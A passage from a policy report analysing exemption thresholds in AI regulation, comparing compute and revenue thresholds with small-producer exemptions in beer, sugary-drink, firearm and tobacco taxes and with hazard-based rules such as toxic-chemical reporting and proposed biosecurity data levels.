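The simplest way to stay exempt would be to train a slightly smaller model. A company that planned to use 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations could get below the American threshold by cutting the run by about 9%, which would probably make little difference to the model's abilities. A company that planned to use ten times the threshold would have to cut more than 90% of its computation, and would almost certainly pay to comply instead. Bunching is therefore most likely among companies that already planned to finish close to the threshold. They couldn't stop just below it and make up the missing training through later fine-tuning, because California counts a developer's own fine-tuning towards the total.

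Distillation would be harder to police. New York's final law leaves out models distilled from a frontier model, so a company could distil someone else's large model and stay well below the threshold. A regulator would struggle to tell whether the company did so because of the law, since companies also distil models to make them cheaper to run.

A developer could also divide the work by hiring an independent contractor, whose revenue California's aggregation rule might not count. Or it could pay a university lab in New York to train a model under the state's exemption for academic research, then use the results. The European Union's research exemption would be harder to use this way, because it covers only models put into service solely for research.

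A developer could do all of these things, but the evidence from builders and French manufacturers can't show that any AI developer has. The usual method for detecting bunching wouldn't help much either. Liu and colleagues had millions of records, but few companies can afford to train a model with close to 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so three models just below the line could easily be a coincidence.

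Regulators would also have trouble checking the figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that compute rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. None of the rules has included an independent technical check on whether the figures are accurate, whether developers have disclosed every relevant training run, or whether they have avoided a threshold by distilling a model or spreading out its training.

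The French dispute shows why a second set of records is useful, since researchers found the under-reporting by comparing tax forms with social security data. For AI, the nearest equivalent is cloud companies' billing data, which already records the type of chip a customer uses and for how long. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as ready to use, but one company's records don't include work that a customer does with another provider or on the customer's own chips. Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy in tests, though nobody has systematically tested it on customers who are trying to disguise their work. Chips that count their own operations would be a more complete solution. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that putting enough of them into use would take another four years.

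Most academic labs are so far below today's compute thresholds that they don't need to do anything to stay exempt. This would change for some groups if a legislature brought back a threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for biological models. Few would be close to it at first, but if Epoch AI is right that data limits biological models more than compute does, those few could use less compute to stay under the threshold and lose very little capability, including dangerous capability.

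### How a fixed compute line weakens over time

A developer that can wait may not need to do anything else to stay under a compute threshold, because better algorithms and training data reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls tenfold in log 10 / log *r* years, which is about 2.1 years when *r* is 3 and about 1.3 years when *r* is 6.

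The next table assumes that some dangerous ability now takes exactly 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and shows how long the requirement would take to fall to lower levels.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | To 10<sup>25</sup>, the EU's line for systemic risk | To 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about what Evo 2 used | To 10<sup>23</sup>, the 2023 US line for biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 3.6 years | 6.3 years |
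| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |

A tenfold fall from today's prices would cut the cost of training such a model from hundreds of millions of dollars to tens of millions. A hundredfold fall would take 2.6 to 4.2 years at these rates. A small company with a few million dollars could then train one, and it would be exempt without having done anything to avoid the law.

Both rates are assumptions, and the true one could be outside this range. Researchers usually infer progress from language models' scores on standard tests, which developers may train their models to pass. Some of the apparent reduction in computation may also come from distillation, in which case the smaller model depends on computation someone else has already done. Puri's finding that the model size needed for a certain average score fell about tenfold in a year seems to imply a faster rate, but a model with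 a tenth of the parameters takes as much computation to train as before if its developer uses ten times as much data. None of these measurements directly tests dangerous abilities. Progress in biological models could be slower than in chatbots if suitable data are scarce, or it could come in sudden jumps when someone publishes a new dataset.

Ansari reports that the computation used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months. A fixed threshold that once covered only the most advanced models will therefore soon cover many ordinary ones. For this reason, one group of researchers he cites wants the European Union to raise its systemic-risk threshold from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations and review it periodically.

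That makes sense if the law is meant to cover whichever models are the most advanced at the time. If it is meant to cover models that could help someone build a weapon, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient, unless defences improve just as quickly. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't let officials lower its threshold. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission update the threshold but sets no formula for doing so.

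To keep covering models of the same ability, a regulator would have to divide the threshold by three to six every year. Within about four to six years, the threshold would reach 10<sup>23</sup> operations and cover some biology groups as well as companies. By then, a developer close to the threshold might have only a small team and a grant, so the cost of complying would be a much stronger reason to stay below it.

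## What happened when excise taxes spared small producers?

A legislature that lowered the threshold for AI developers would have to decide whose work counts towards it and how abruptly the exemption ends. Governments have made both decisions many times for drinks, guns and tobacco. They have less often measured how producers responded, so some of these cases are better evidence about how to write an exemption than about its effects.

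### Sugary drinks

The British Soft Drinks Industry Levy resembles a corrective tax on AI more closely than the other cases do, because the government introduced it to reduce harm and exempted small producers completely. Under the *Finance Act 2017*, a drink counts as a firm's own if the firm markets it under its own name, even if another company packages it. A brand therefore can't stay under the million-litre threshold by dividing its bottling among contractors. The Act also counts connected persons' production toward the threshold.

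A similar rule for AI would attribute a model trained by a contractor to the company that released it, which California's aggregation rule might not do.

Only drinks with enough sugar to be taxable count towards the million litres. A firm that sells 20 million litres of diet lemonade and 900,000 litres of the sugary kind is therefore exempt. The exemption depends on how much of the harmful product a firm makes, not on the firm's total size.

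A producer must register within 30 days of the end of a month in which its output of liable drinks passes the threshold, according to *Register for Soft Drinks Industry Levy*. The official guidance in *Submit your Soft Drinks Industry Levy return* (2018) excuses firms registered only as small producers from sending a return when they have nothing to report. The tax authority, HMRC, still learns about many of these firms because companies that package drinks for others must report how many litres they packed for each small producer, according to *Submit a return and pay the Soft Drinks Industry Levy*. Cloud companies could similarly report on small AI developers that rent their chips.

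The exemption ends abruptly at a million litres a year. At the levy's original lower rate of 18p a litre, a firm with steady sales just above that threshold would owe about £180,000 a year, and a firm just below it would owe nothing. HMRC had commissioned interviews with 50 small producers and importers to help set the exemption. The producers' output ranged from 100 litres a year to tens of millions, according to Tax Journal's notice on the *Soft Drinks Industry Levy*.

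There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of how many firms now keep their output below the exemption threshold to avoid the tax. Some probably do, but a firm near the threshold can also avoid the tax by using less sugar, which is what the government wanted. An AI developer near a revenue or compute threshold has no equivalent option, because making its model safer wouldn't change its revenue or compute.

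### How a taper changed brewers' tax

British beer duty had a more gradual design. From 2002 a scheme called Small Brewers Relief gave small breweries a lower rate, which HM Treasury's *Small Brewers Relief* (2021) explains in detail. A brewery that had made 5,000 hectolitres or less in the previous year paid half the full rate (a hectolitre is 100 litres). A brewery that had made more, up to 30,000, paid this share of the full rate, where *P* is the previous year's production in hectolitres:

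(*P* − 2,500) / *P*

Suppose a brewery makes beer of 4% strength and produces the same amount every year. In 2020 the full duty on this beer was £76.32 a hectolitre. If the brewery made 5,000 hectolitres, it paid half the full rate, £38.16 a hectolitre, or £190,800 in total. If it made 5,001, it paid the equivalent of the full rate on 2,501 hectolitres, or £190,876.32. The extra hectolitre therefore cost £76.32 in duty, twice as much as the one before it.

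If the relief had ended at 5,000 hectolitres, the brewery would have owed the full rate on all 5,001, and the extra hectolitre would have cost £190,876. With a taper, the rate on additional beer still doubles at the threshold, but the brewery keeps the relief it already has.

| Yearly output (hectolitres) | Share of full rate | Total duty | Duty on one more hectolitre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 50% | £152,640 | £38.16 |
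| 5,000 | 50% | £190,800 | £76.32 |
| 10,000 | 75% | £572,400 | £76.32 |
| 40,000 | 95.8% | £2,925,575 | £82.68 |

Above 30,000 hectolitres the government withdrew the relief gradually, so each additional hectolitre added slightly more than the full rate to a brewery's duty bill. Until 2004, a brewery that passed 30,000 hectolitres lost the whole relief at once, then worth around £128,000.

Medium-sized brewers still complained about the jump at 5,000 hectolitres. The Treasury estimated that, for beer of average strength, it raised the cost of producing another hectolitre by 30%. One brewer with the potential to make 6,000 hectolitres admitted to keeping production just below 5,000, partly because of the relief and partly because it lacked the money to expand. The Treasury also estimated that a brewery making 4% beer would have to reach about 113,000 hectolitres before economies of scale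 made up for the lost relief. It called this figure illustrative because it had fitted a curve to very scattered survey answers.

Yet HMRC found no cluster of breweries just below the threshold. Breweries making between 4,000 and 5,000 hectolitres were about 2% of the total in both 2002 and 2019. The Treasury suggests there may have been too few breweries of that size, around 40, for a cluster to show.

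The taper is another likely reason. The Treasury's estimates of costs and prices imply that an average brewery making 5,100 hectolitres would have gained only about £2,000 a year by cutting back to 5,000. If the relief had ended abruptly, it would have gained more than £200,000 from the same cut. British builders, whose tax bills jump when they cross the VAT threshold, do bunch below it.

The relief responded late to growth, a weakness that some AI laws share. A brewery's rate depended on its production in the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing brewery kept its old rate until January. The Treasury worried that brewers might hold down production until the end of the year to secure a low rate for the next. California's AI law also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company whose sales rose from $400 million to $2 billion in a year would have only the light duties that year.

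### Who gained from the beer relief?

A lower tax should help small producers take sales from larger ones, and the beer figures fit this. Between 2011 and 2017, members of the Society of Independent Brewers that made between 1,000 and 5,000 hectolitres a year increased their combined output by 63%, while the combined output of those that made between 60,000 and 200,000 fell by 6%. The relief cost the government £15 million in 2002 and £65 million in 2019, although British brewers made about a third less beer in 2019 than in 2002.

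The relief may not have caused much of the change. The number of spirits producers in England grew from 23 to 228 between 2010 and 2019 without such relief. Small breweries also multiplied across Europe, and the Treasury found no robust link between a country's growth and the generosity of its scheme. The economists Geoff Pugh, John Wyld and David Tyrrall found that breweries opened at a faster rate after 2002, though they had no control group, and found no sign that breweries survived better.

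The Treasury concluded that the tax relief had probably increased the number of small breweries without making each one more profitable. Small brewers have little bargaining power, so pub companies and distributors could demand lower prices and keep most of the benefit.

In 2020 the government announced that it would start to withdraw the relief at 2,100 hectolitres instead of 5,000, but would withdraw it more gradually. It argued that production costs fall fastest up to about 2,000 hectolitres, so breweries making between 2,100 and 5,000 were getting more help than they needed. More than 80% of breweries made less than 2,100 and would have lost nothing. The Society of Independent Brewers replied that there was no "economic, political or moral reason" to withdraw relief from anyone below 5,000.

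Brewers' views of the scheme depended largely on their size. In the Treasury's 2019 survey, 74% of those making less than 5,000 hectolitres were happy with it, but only 16% of those making between 5,000 and 60,000 were. HM Treasury's *Small Brewers Relief Technical consultation response* (2021) describes the same split among the 101 replies to its proposals. One brewer said the lower starting point would hurt at least 150 small breweries, while another thought any higher figure would make the reform pointless.

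Pugh and Tyrrall contributed a paper that revealed an underlying disagreement about the purpose of the relief. If it was meant to cancel out large brewers' cost advantage, it should have followed the cost curve closely, but some overcompensation was acceptable if the aim was to create a niche for small breweries. Pugh and Tyrrall favoured the more modest aim of encouraging development at the small end of the industry, and doubted that the survey data were robust enough to justify a major change.

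### The 2023 replacement

In August 2023 the government replaced the scheme with Small Producer Relief, which also covers cider and other drinks below 8.5% alcohol. To qualify, a producer must make no more than 4,500 hectolitres of pure alcohol a year, according to *Draught Relief and Small Producer Relief*. That equals 112,500 hectolitres of beer at 4%. A threshold based on alcohol matches the harm from drinking more closely than one based on volume, since a litre of strong cider now counts for more than a litre of weak beer.

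The relief has rules to stop firms from qualifying artificially. A producer that makes at least half its alcohol under licence for other companies can't claim it. Connected businesses must count their production together, and according to *How your business set up can affect your eligibility*, these can include businesses controlled by different members of a family. This can reduce the relief for firms that merge for sensible reasons as well as for those that split artificially, so firms that merge may get transitional relief for three years.

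The relief's gradual design made the tax harder to calculate. *Find out your Alcohol Duty rates* explains that a producer must know how much alcohol it made last year, estimate this year's production and identify anything it made under licence. Barry Watts of the Society of Independent Brewers told Financial Accountant that brewers put their total into "a complex formula" and consult a series of lookup tables. They then subtract from the headline rate a cash discount that varies with the type and strength of the drink. The government's online calculator does some of this for them. The relief doesn't save small producers any paperwork, because they also need approval and must file returns like everyone else.

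There are no official findings yet on whether the new taper encouraged small producers to grow. *Evaluation of Alcohol Duty Reforms* (2026) announced a study of this in April 2026 but gave no publication date. Meanwhile, the October 2026 Budget added £10 million for around 2,000 small brewers and cider makers, or about £5,000 each on average, according to *Healey confirms alcohol duty rise alongside £10m relief for small brewers* (Fraser, 2026).

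### American beer

The United States taxes beer in bands. A brewer that makes no more than 2 million barrels a year (a barrel is about 117 litres) pays $3.50 a barrel on the first 60,000 and $16 on the rest. Larger brewers pay $16 a barrel on their first 6 million and $18 on the rest. When a small brewer makes its 60,001st barrel, it pays $16 on that barrel but still pays $3.50 on each of the first 60,000.

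The tax still jumps at 2 million barrels, where a brewer loses the low rate on its first 60,000. This adds $750,000 to a bill that is already $31.25 million, an increase of only 2.4%. Congress in effect put the abrupt loss where it would matter least. A legislature could do the same for AI by withdrawing most relief gradually among small developers and ending the rest once companies are large enough that losing it barely affects them.

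American law makes breweries under common ownership share one allowance of 60,000 barrels and one limit of 2 million. It also treats unrelated companies as one taxpayer if they make beer under a similar brand, licence or franchise. A similar rule for AI could group developers by the model they started from. A rule based on ownership would treat the 58 models in Epoch AI's database that build on ESM-2 as unrelated. But grouping them would be hard on a lab that had only downloaded the same public weights, since it would have no control over the other developers.

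Small American brewers must still file tax returns, but they can file less often than large ones. A brewer that expects to owe no more than $50,000 in a year can file quarterly, and one that expects to owe no more than $1,000 can file once a year. The number of breweries had been rising for years before Congress cut the rates in 2017, so the increase since then is weak evidence of the lower rates' effect.

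### Fewer than 50 guns

The harm a gun can do doesn't depend on the size of its maker. But the United States exempts anyone who makes or imports fewer than 50 guns in a calendar year from its excise tax on firearms. The tax is 10% of the price for pistols and revolvers and 11% for other guns, according to the Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau (TTB).

This exemption ends in a notch, so crossing the threshold makes a company's whole output for the year taxable. In an example from *FAET FAQs*, an archived set of official answers, a company owes nothing on the 20 guns it makes one year, then owes tax on all 55 it makes the next. If a gunsmith sells hunting rifles for, say, $2,000 each, the fiftieth rifle adds $11,000 to the year's tax bill. A gunsmith who expects to make 50 has a strong reason to stop at 49, but there doesn't appear to be a published study of how many do.

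The rules do block two ways around the limit. Companies in the same controlled group have to add their guns together. A company also can't avoid the tax by delaying sales, because the exemption depends on the year of manufacture. In an example from the Federal Register (2007), a company makes 50 guns in 2006, another 50 in 2007 and 20 in 2008, then sells all 120 in 2009. It owes tax only on the 100 made in 2006 and 2007.

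According to TTB, an exempt maker must keep documents that prove its right to the exemption. If it paid the tax early in the year but made fewer than 50 guns by year's end, it can claim a refund. The tax exemption does not affect other gun laws. Anyone in the business of making guns, however few, needs a federal licence, must put serial numbers on the guns and must report production each year.

This separation would also be useful in AI regulation. A government could decide that a tax on a university lab isn't worth collecting and still require the lab to register its model and report what the model can do. But the gun tax is a poor guide to whether an exemption causes harm, because its revenue pays for wildlife conservation. Exempting a gunsmith takes some money from conservation but leaves in place the licensing rules that protect the public. An exemption from an AI safety law would usually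 remove the protection itself.

### India's small bidi makers

Bidis are hand-rolled Indian cigarettes made of tobacco wrapped in a leaf. India historically exempted producers from its central excise duty if they made fewer than 2 million bidis a year (Goodchild, Munish and colleagues, 2020, *Revisiting the tax treatment of bidis in India*) and used no machines (*Economic research on bidi industry in India*). Goodchild and colleagues estimate that Indians smoked about 400 billion bidis a year, of which 125 billion, or 31%, were exempt.

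They reached this figure by estimating from a national survey how many bidis people smoked, then subtracting the number on which producers had paid duty. The remainder includes any bidis that large producers sold illegally without paying duty, as well as errors in the survey. Goodchild and colleagues give a range of 18% to 40% for the exempt share. Newslaundry's *India’s unregulated bidis harm workers, consumers* (2025) mentions estimates of total consumption as high as 1.2 trillion. If that were right and the duty-paid figure stayed the same, producers would have paid no duty on about 77% of bidis.

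Goodchild and colleagues say manufacturers can use the exemption to avoid tax through networks of small shell companies, but they don't measure how many did. If all 125 billion exempt bidis came from makers just under the limit, there would be 62,500 makers. That many could exist in an industry where many people roll bidis at home, so the volume alone doesn't prove that large manufacturers split themselves up.

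The incentive to split was once weak. In 2010 the basic duty on hand-made bidis was 8 rupees per 1,000, according to *Excise Duty on Beedi* (2010), a ministerial answer to the Lok Sabha, India's lower house. A shell company that made almost 2 million bidis a year would have saved only about 16,000 rupees, which might not have been worth the trouble of running it.

The incentive to split businesses became much stronger after India introduced a 28% sales tax on bidis in 2017. From 2019, the exemption covered businesses with turnover below 4 million rupees. At the prices Goodchild and colleagues use, a business could make about 7.7 million bidis, stay under the limit and save roughly 1.2 million rupees. Evidence from before 2017 could therefore understate how much splitting the later exemption encouraged.

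Duty-paid production fell from about 400 billion bidis a year in the 2000s to about 275 billion in 2016–17. Exempt producers may have taken some of those sales, or people may have smoked less. Goodchild and colleagues can't tell, because the authorities monitored the industry poorly. If India had kept a simple register of exempt makers, with their owners and yearly output, researchers could at least have looked for makers that shared owners or reported output just below the limit.

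The paper also predicts that if India ended the exemptions, the price of an exempt pack would rise by 28%, total consumption would fall by 6%, and 2.2 million fewer adults would smoke bidis. These predictions are based on how smokers have responded to other price changes. They also assume that the government could collect the tax from thousands of small makers, which Goodchild and colleagues accept would cost more and need better enforcement.

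Raising the duty while keeping the exemption could make the problem worse, because exempt bidis would become relatively cheaper. Goodchild and colleagues point to Indonesia, where the supply of clove cigarettes from lightly taxed producers expanded until the government banned new small and medium-sized producers. Stricter safety requirements for large AI companies could similarly make exempt developers more attractive, especially to the few users who want to avoid identity checks and are the people those checks are meant for.

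### Cigarette makers outside the 1998 settlement

The American cigarette market provides clearer evidence of exempt firms gaining sales. In November 1998 the four largest manufacturers settled lawsuits brought by 46 states. They agreed to yearly payments that rise and fall with the number of cigarettes they sell, so the settlement works much like a tax on their products. Companies that didn't join didn't owe these payments and could charge less.

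The states had expected this and passed laws requiring companies outside the settlement to put a similar amount per cigarette into escrow, where the money would be held for 25 years in case a state sued and won. This was a sensible answer to the problem of judgment-proof firms, but the laws included a generous refund. A company could take back any deposit above the state's share of what the company would have paid nationally if it had joined the settlement.

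Suppose a company sold all its cigarettes in one state, which received 2% of the settlement money. The company deposited $1 million, the same amount it would have paid as a member. The state's share of that payment would have been $20,000, so the company could reclaim $980,000. Companies that concentrated their sales in a few states therefore avoided nearly the whole cost.

Outside companies' share of the cigarette market rose from less than 1% in 1997 to about 8% in 2003. From around 2003, most states removed the refund and allowed shops to sell only brands whose makers had certified compliance. The outside companies' share then fell somewhat. Other things affected cigarette sales in those years, but the gain in market share fits the cost advantage well.

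These companies were exempt because they hadn't signed an agreement, and some grew quite large. By contrast, small companies that joined the settlement early paid nothing on sales up to their 1998 market share, or 125% of their 1997 share if that was higher, and paid on any sales beyond it. They could therefore keep their exemption but couldn't use it to expand. A fixed historical allowance like this wouldn't suit AI, because most developers have little history and a lab's next model may be far more capable than its last.

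### One model, many copies

In the excise cases, the amount a producer can make under the exemption limits the harm. A gunsmith who makes 49 rifles a year can't arm more than 49 people with them, however dangerous each rifle is. If 100 makers of sugary drinks each produce 900,000 litres, just below the threshold, they add 90 million litres in total, and the government can reduce that total by lowering the threshold. Splitting a producer into smaller ones matters in these cases because it multiplies the exempt units.

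An AI developer wouldn't need to split into smaller companies to qualify for an exemption based on output. If a law exempted anyone who released fewer than 50 models a year, almost every university lab would qualify, and a single open model could still reach any number of users. Aggregation rules would stop a rich company from using a small one to claim the exemption, but they wouldn't limit what an independent lab could release.

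A regulator could try counting downloads instead. The count would miss copies users passed to each other and would include models that people downloaded but never ran. It would also come too late to affect the copies people already had.

The comparison with excise taxes works better for models that developers keep on their own servers. A developer can count requests, much as a brewer counts hectolitres, so a government could charge for each request and exempt developers that handle only a few. The number of requests would be a fair measure of the administrative burden, but it would be a poor measure of danger, because one dangerous protein design matters more than a million harmless ones.

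A taper is also harder to apply to regulatory requirements than to taxes. A brewery can pay 75% of the full tax rate, but three-quarters of a security audit may be useless. Legislators could instead add requirements in steps, starting with registration and a cheap screening assessment, and require audits only from developers with more money or more worrying models.

The beer schemes also serve a purpose largely unrelated to the cost of collecting tax. Ross Martin's *What is Small Brewers Relief?* lists the British government's reasons as helping small brewers compete and get their beer to market, and maintaining diversity in the industry. The beer relief extended to 60,000 hectolitres. The cider duty exemption looks much more like a de minimis exemption, since at the time of the 2021 consultation it covered only makers producing less than 70 hectolitres.

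California's $500 million threshold is more like the beer relief. A company with $400 million in revenue can easily afford to write a risk assessment, so the cost of compliance can't explain why it is exempt. Helping it compete might be a good reason, but then legislators should weigh that benefit against the danger of its models, which the Treasury never had to do for small breweries' beer.

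## Can an exemption follow the hazard instead of the developer's size?

Rules on dangerous materials often exempt small quantities too, but the exempt quantity depends on the material. An American factory can leave 20,000 pounds of one toxic chemical out of its reports but must report a single gram of another. An equivalent exemption for AI would depend on what went into a model or what it can do, regardless of who built it.

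### Toxic chemicals

The Toxics Release Inventory, run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), is a public register of the toxic chemicals that American facilities release or manage as waste. In 1987, the first reporting year, the reporting threshold was 75,000 pounds of a chemical made or processed, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Thresholds for reporting* (2010). For most chemicals, the threshold is now 25,000 pounds, or 10,000 pounds if the facility uses the chemical in another way, for example as a cleaning solvent.

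EPA's *Persistent Bioaccumulative Toxic (PBT) Chemicals* (1999) lowered the thresholds for a group of chemicals that stay in the environment for years and build up in living things. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Lower thresholds for chemicals of special concern* (2022) lists a threshold of 100 pounds for the pesticide aldrin. A later copy of the same rule, FindLaw's *Lower thresholds for chemicals of special concern*, lists 10 pounds for mercury compounds and 0.1 grams for dioxins. The dioxin threshold is more than 100 million times smaller than the ordinary one.

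The inventory also has a de minimis exemption based on concentration. A facility can ignore a listed chemical that makes up less than 1% of a mixture, or less than 0.1% if the chemical causes cancer. The exempt amount can still be large when the volume is large, since 0.5% of a million pounds is 5,000 pounds. EPA therefore withdrew the exemption for the persistent chemicals.

EPA took longer to remove the concentration exemption for PFAS, a large family of synthetic chemicals that barely break down. Congress added 172 of them to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) from 2020, with a reporting threshold of 100 pounds, but the exemption still applied. In the first year EPA received only 89 reports, from 38 facilities, according to its *Changes to Reporting Requirements for Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* (2023). In *EPA Requires TRI Reporting of Small Concentrations of PFAS*, the law firm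 Kelley Drye blames the exemption and contrasts the few reports with the about 120,000 facilities that may handle PFAS. Many of those facilities probably handle too little to have to report even without the exemption.

EPA removed the exemption for PFAS starting with the 2024 reporting year and expected between 623 and 2,015 extra reports a year. Its cost estimates work out at about $5,300 per extra report in the first year and $2,500 after that. It calculated that the change would affect at most 1,333 small businesses and cost none of them more than 1% of revenue. Many commenters on the proposal thought EPA had underestimated the burden.

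In the PFAS case, Congress set a low threshold for a dangerous group of products, but a general exemption elsewhere in the rules undid much of its effect. AI laws could have the same problem. For example, New York's exemption for academic research could undo much of the effect of a lower compute threshold for biological models.

The inventory still normally exempts facilities with fewer than ten full-time employees, but EPA can require any particular facility that handles a listed chemical to report. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Toxic Chemical Release Reporting* (2021) lists the grounds for doing so, which include how toxic the chemical is, how close the facility is to where people live and what it has released before. A similar power over AI developers would let a regulator cover one worrying lab without writing a rule for all developers.

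A threshold can depend on a substance's form as well as its identity. Under US emergency planning rules, reproduced in Lexaris' *40 CFR Part 355*, some solids have two thresholds, such as 500 and 10,000 pounds, and the lower one applies if the solid is a fine powder, presumably because powder spreads more easily. An AI law could likewise set a stricter threshold for a model with open weights than for the same model kept on its developer's servers.

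### Hazardous waste and select agents

EPA's hazardous-waste rules set a much lower threshold for the most dangerous waste, so a small workshop can have the same duties as a big factory. A site that produces no more than 100 kilograms of ordinary hazardous waste and no more than 1 kilogram of acutely hazardous waste in a month is a "very small quantity generator" with few duties. A site that produces at least 1,000 kilograms of the ordinary kind or more than 1 kilogram of the acute kind in a month is a large generator with the full set of duties.

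Even the smallest generators of waste must work out whether it is hazardous and send it somewhere authorised to take it. The exemption applies only after they have checked. Most AI laws, by contrast, never require a developer below the compute threshold to consider whether its model is dangerous.

The select-agent rules are a closer comparison. Select agents are the viruses, bacteria and toxins that the US government considers most dangerous, and laboratories must register before holding them. The rules exempt toxins up to a limit for each principal investigator (the scientist in charge of a project). The limit is 1 milligram for botulinum neurotoxin and 1,000 milligrams for ricin.

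The rules don't exempt even small amounts of a live virus or bacterium, because these can multiply. A toxin is used up, so limiting the quantity limits the harm. A model with open weights resembles the virus because it can be copied. But someone can ask the government to exclude a weakened strain by submitting evidence that it poses no severe threat. An AI law could similarly start with no exemptions for a narrow group of models and let developers apply to have a harmless one excluded.

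### Why 50 tonnes works for carbon

An exemption can be based on a simple quantity when harm closely follows that quantity. The European Union's carbon border levy charges importers for the greenhouse gases emitted in making goods such as steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser. In 2025 the EU exempted importers that bring in no more than 50 tonnes of these goods a year. The European Commission estimated that this would exempt about 90% of importers while still covering about 99% of the emissions.

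A tonne of aluminium causes more emissions than a tonne of cement, but a firm that imports 40 tonnes of either can't be responsible for much of Europe's total. A few large importers also bring in most of the goods. The exemption leaves out a far smaller share of emissions than De Cara and colleagues' best exemption for farms, which left out about half.

The EU chose 50 tonnes by first deciding what share of emissions it wanted to keep covered, and the Commission can adjust the figure if trade patterns change. Nobody can currently set a compute threshold for AI models this way, because legislators can estimate the share of developers it would exempt but have no way to estimate how much of the danger would remain covered.

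### An exemption the regulator can withdraw

American food-safety law exempts some small farms from most of its standards for growing fruit and vegetables. A farm qualifies if its food sales average less than $500,000 a year, adjusted for inflation, and it sells mostly to consumers or to nearby shops and restaurants. It must still show customers its name and address, so that investigators can trace bad food.

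The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can withdraw the exemption from an individual farm if it is investigating an outbreak of illness directly linked to the farm, or if conditions there threaten public health. The FDA has to tell the farm why and give it a chance to respond. A farm that loses its exemption normally has 120 days to comply, and can later ask for the exemption back.

A regulator that can withdraw an exemption can be generous at first, because it can correct a mistake. This works for produce because it is perishable. If the FDA withdraws a lettuce grower's exemption in June, the next crop should be safer, and the old one is mostly gone. Withdrawing an open-model developer's exemption after an incident would make its next model safer but leave every copy of the last one in circulation. The regulator would therefore have to act on a warning sign before release, much as EPA can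 bring a facility under its rules because of what it handles.

### Training data as a trigger

A developer knows what data it plans to use before it trains a model, and the data affect what a biological model can do. When ESM3's developers left viral proteins out of its training data, the model did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. The revoked 2023 executive order used training data as a crude trigger by setting a lower compute threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequences.

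A more precise version, described in the blog post *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), appeared in *Science* in February 2026. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much the data could add to dangerous abilities. The table follows *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), a preprint by several of the same researchers (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues).

| Level | Kind of data | Proposed access |
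|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genetic and protein data that teach a model general patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Data on traits, such as the range of hosts, of virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited users with hardware keys |
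| 3 | Data on traits, such as transmissibility, of virus families likely to infect humans | Approval for each use, in a secure computing environment |
| 4 | Data on variants with more dangerous traits than known natural strains, from families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance, with the strictest monitoring |

Researchers in the secure environments bring their code to the data and take away only checked results. Bloomfield and colleagues would not let them export the weights of models trained there on high-hazard data.

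The proposal restricts access to data and doesn't mention exempting developers, but a legislature could use the same levels to decide which developers to exempt. It might exempt anyone who uses only data from levels 0 to 2. To qualify, a small lab would have to list its datasets and look up their levels. If it fine-tuned someone else's model, it would also need to know what data the original developer had used.

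Many general protein databases contain viral proteins, so a trigger at level 1 could apply to many ordinary models, while a trigger at level 3 would apply to far fewer.

Under the proposal, the scientist in charge of a project would classify its data before collecting them, ideally with a simple official tool. A local or regional committee would then check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules and review the most worrying cases, and scientists could appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues want clear rules because past policies asked scientists to judge what was "reasonably anticipated", which people can interpret differently. They concede that their categories aren't yet precise enough, and that someone still has to specify virus families, data types and quantities.

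The levels should go out of date more slowly than a compute threshold, since better algorithms don't change what a dataset contains. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) expects biological tools to keep needing large datasets. But if models learn to infer dangerous traits from harmless-looking data, the levels will be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well a virus will reproduce from sequences, without data on its traits.

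A trigger at level 3 would miss a capable model trained only on sequences. Because the proposal covers only newly created data, the trigger would also miss models trained on older data unless the legislature classified existing datasets too. But it would cover a vaccine researcher's small model that predicts one harmless property from level 3 data. Even careful developers currently have little help in judging their data. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data pose meaningful risks.

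Data levels could also slow the response to an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that scientists shared the virus's first genome on 10 January 2020, and that companies were designing vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The proposal allows exceptions for outbreaks, but a committee would have had to grant one before anybody knew how serious this one was. A trigger that applied only to releasing models would avoid most of this problem, because scientists could still share the data freely.

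A data threshold would also give developers a useful way to stay exempt. They could leave out the riskiest data, much as a drinks company can use less sugar to avoid a sugar tax.

### A list of functions of concern

Legislators could instead list capabilities that would disqualify a model from the exemption. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) adapts such a list from US policy on risky laboratory research. It has 13 entries, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or helping it evade immunity, each with examples of what an AI model might contribute.

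They prefer a list of functions to a list of named pathogens. A pathogen list has clear boundaries, but it leaves out anything new, and engineers can move traits from one organism to another. Attackers' likely aims change slowly, so a list of functions should last longer. It would still need additions, and EPA's chemical list offers one model for making them. Anyone can petition EPA to add or remove a chemical, and EPA must respond within 180 days. If a state governor asks for an addition, the chemical goes on the list automatically unless EPA acts within that time.

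A developer would have to decide whether its model could perform any function on the list. That is easy for a tool that counts cells in photographs, but difficult for a model such as Evo 2, which was trained on genomes in general and has no single purpose. The developer would probably decide first, even though it would benefit from answering no, and a regulator would check some of the answers.

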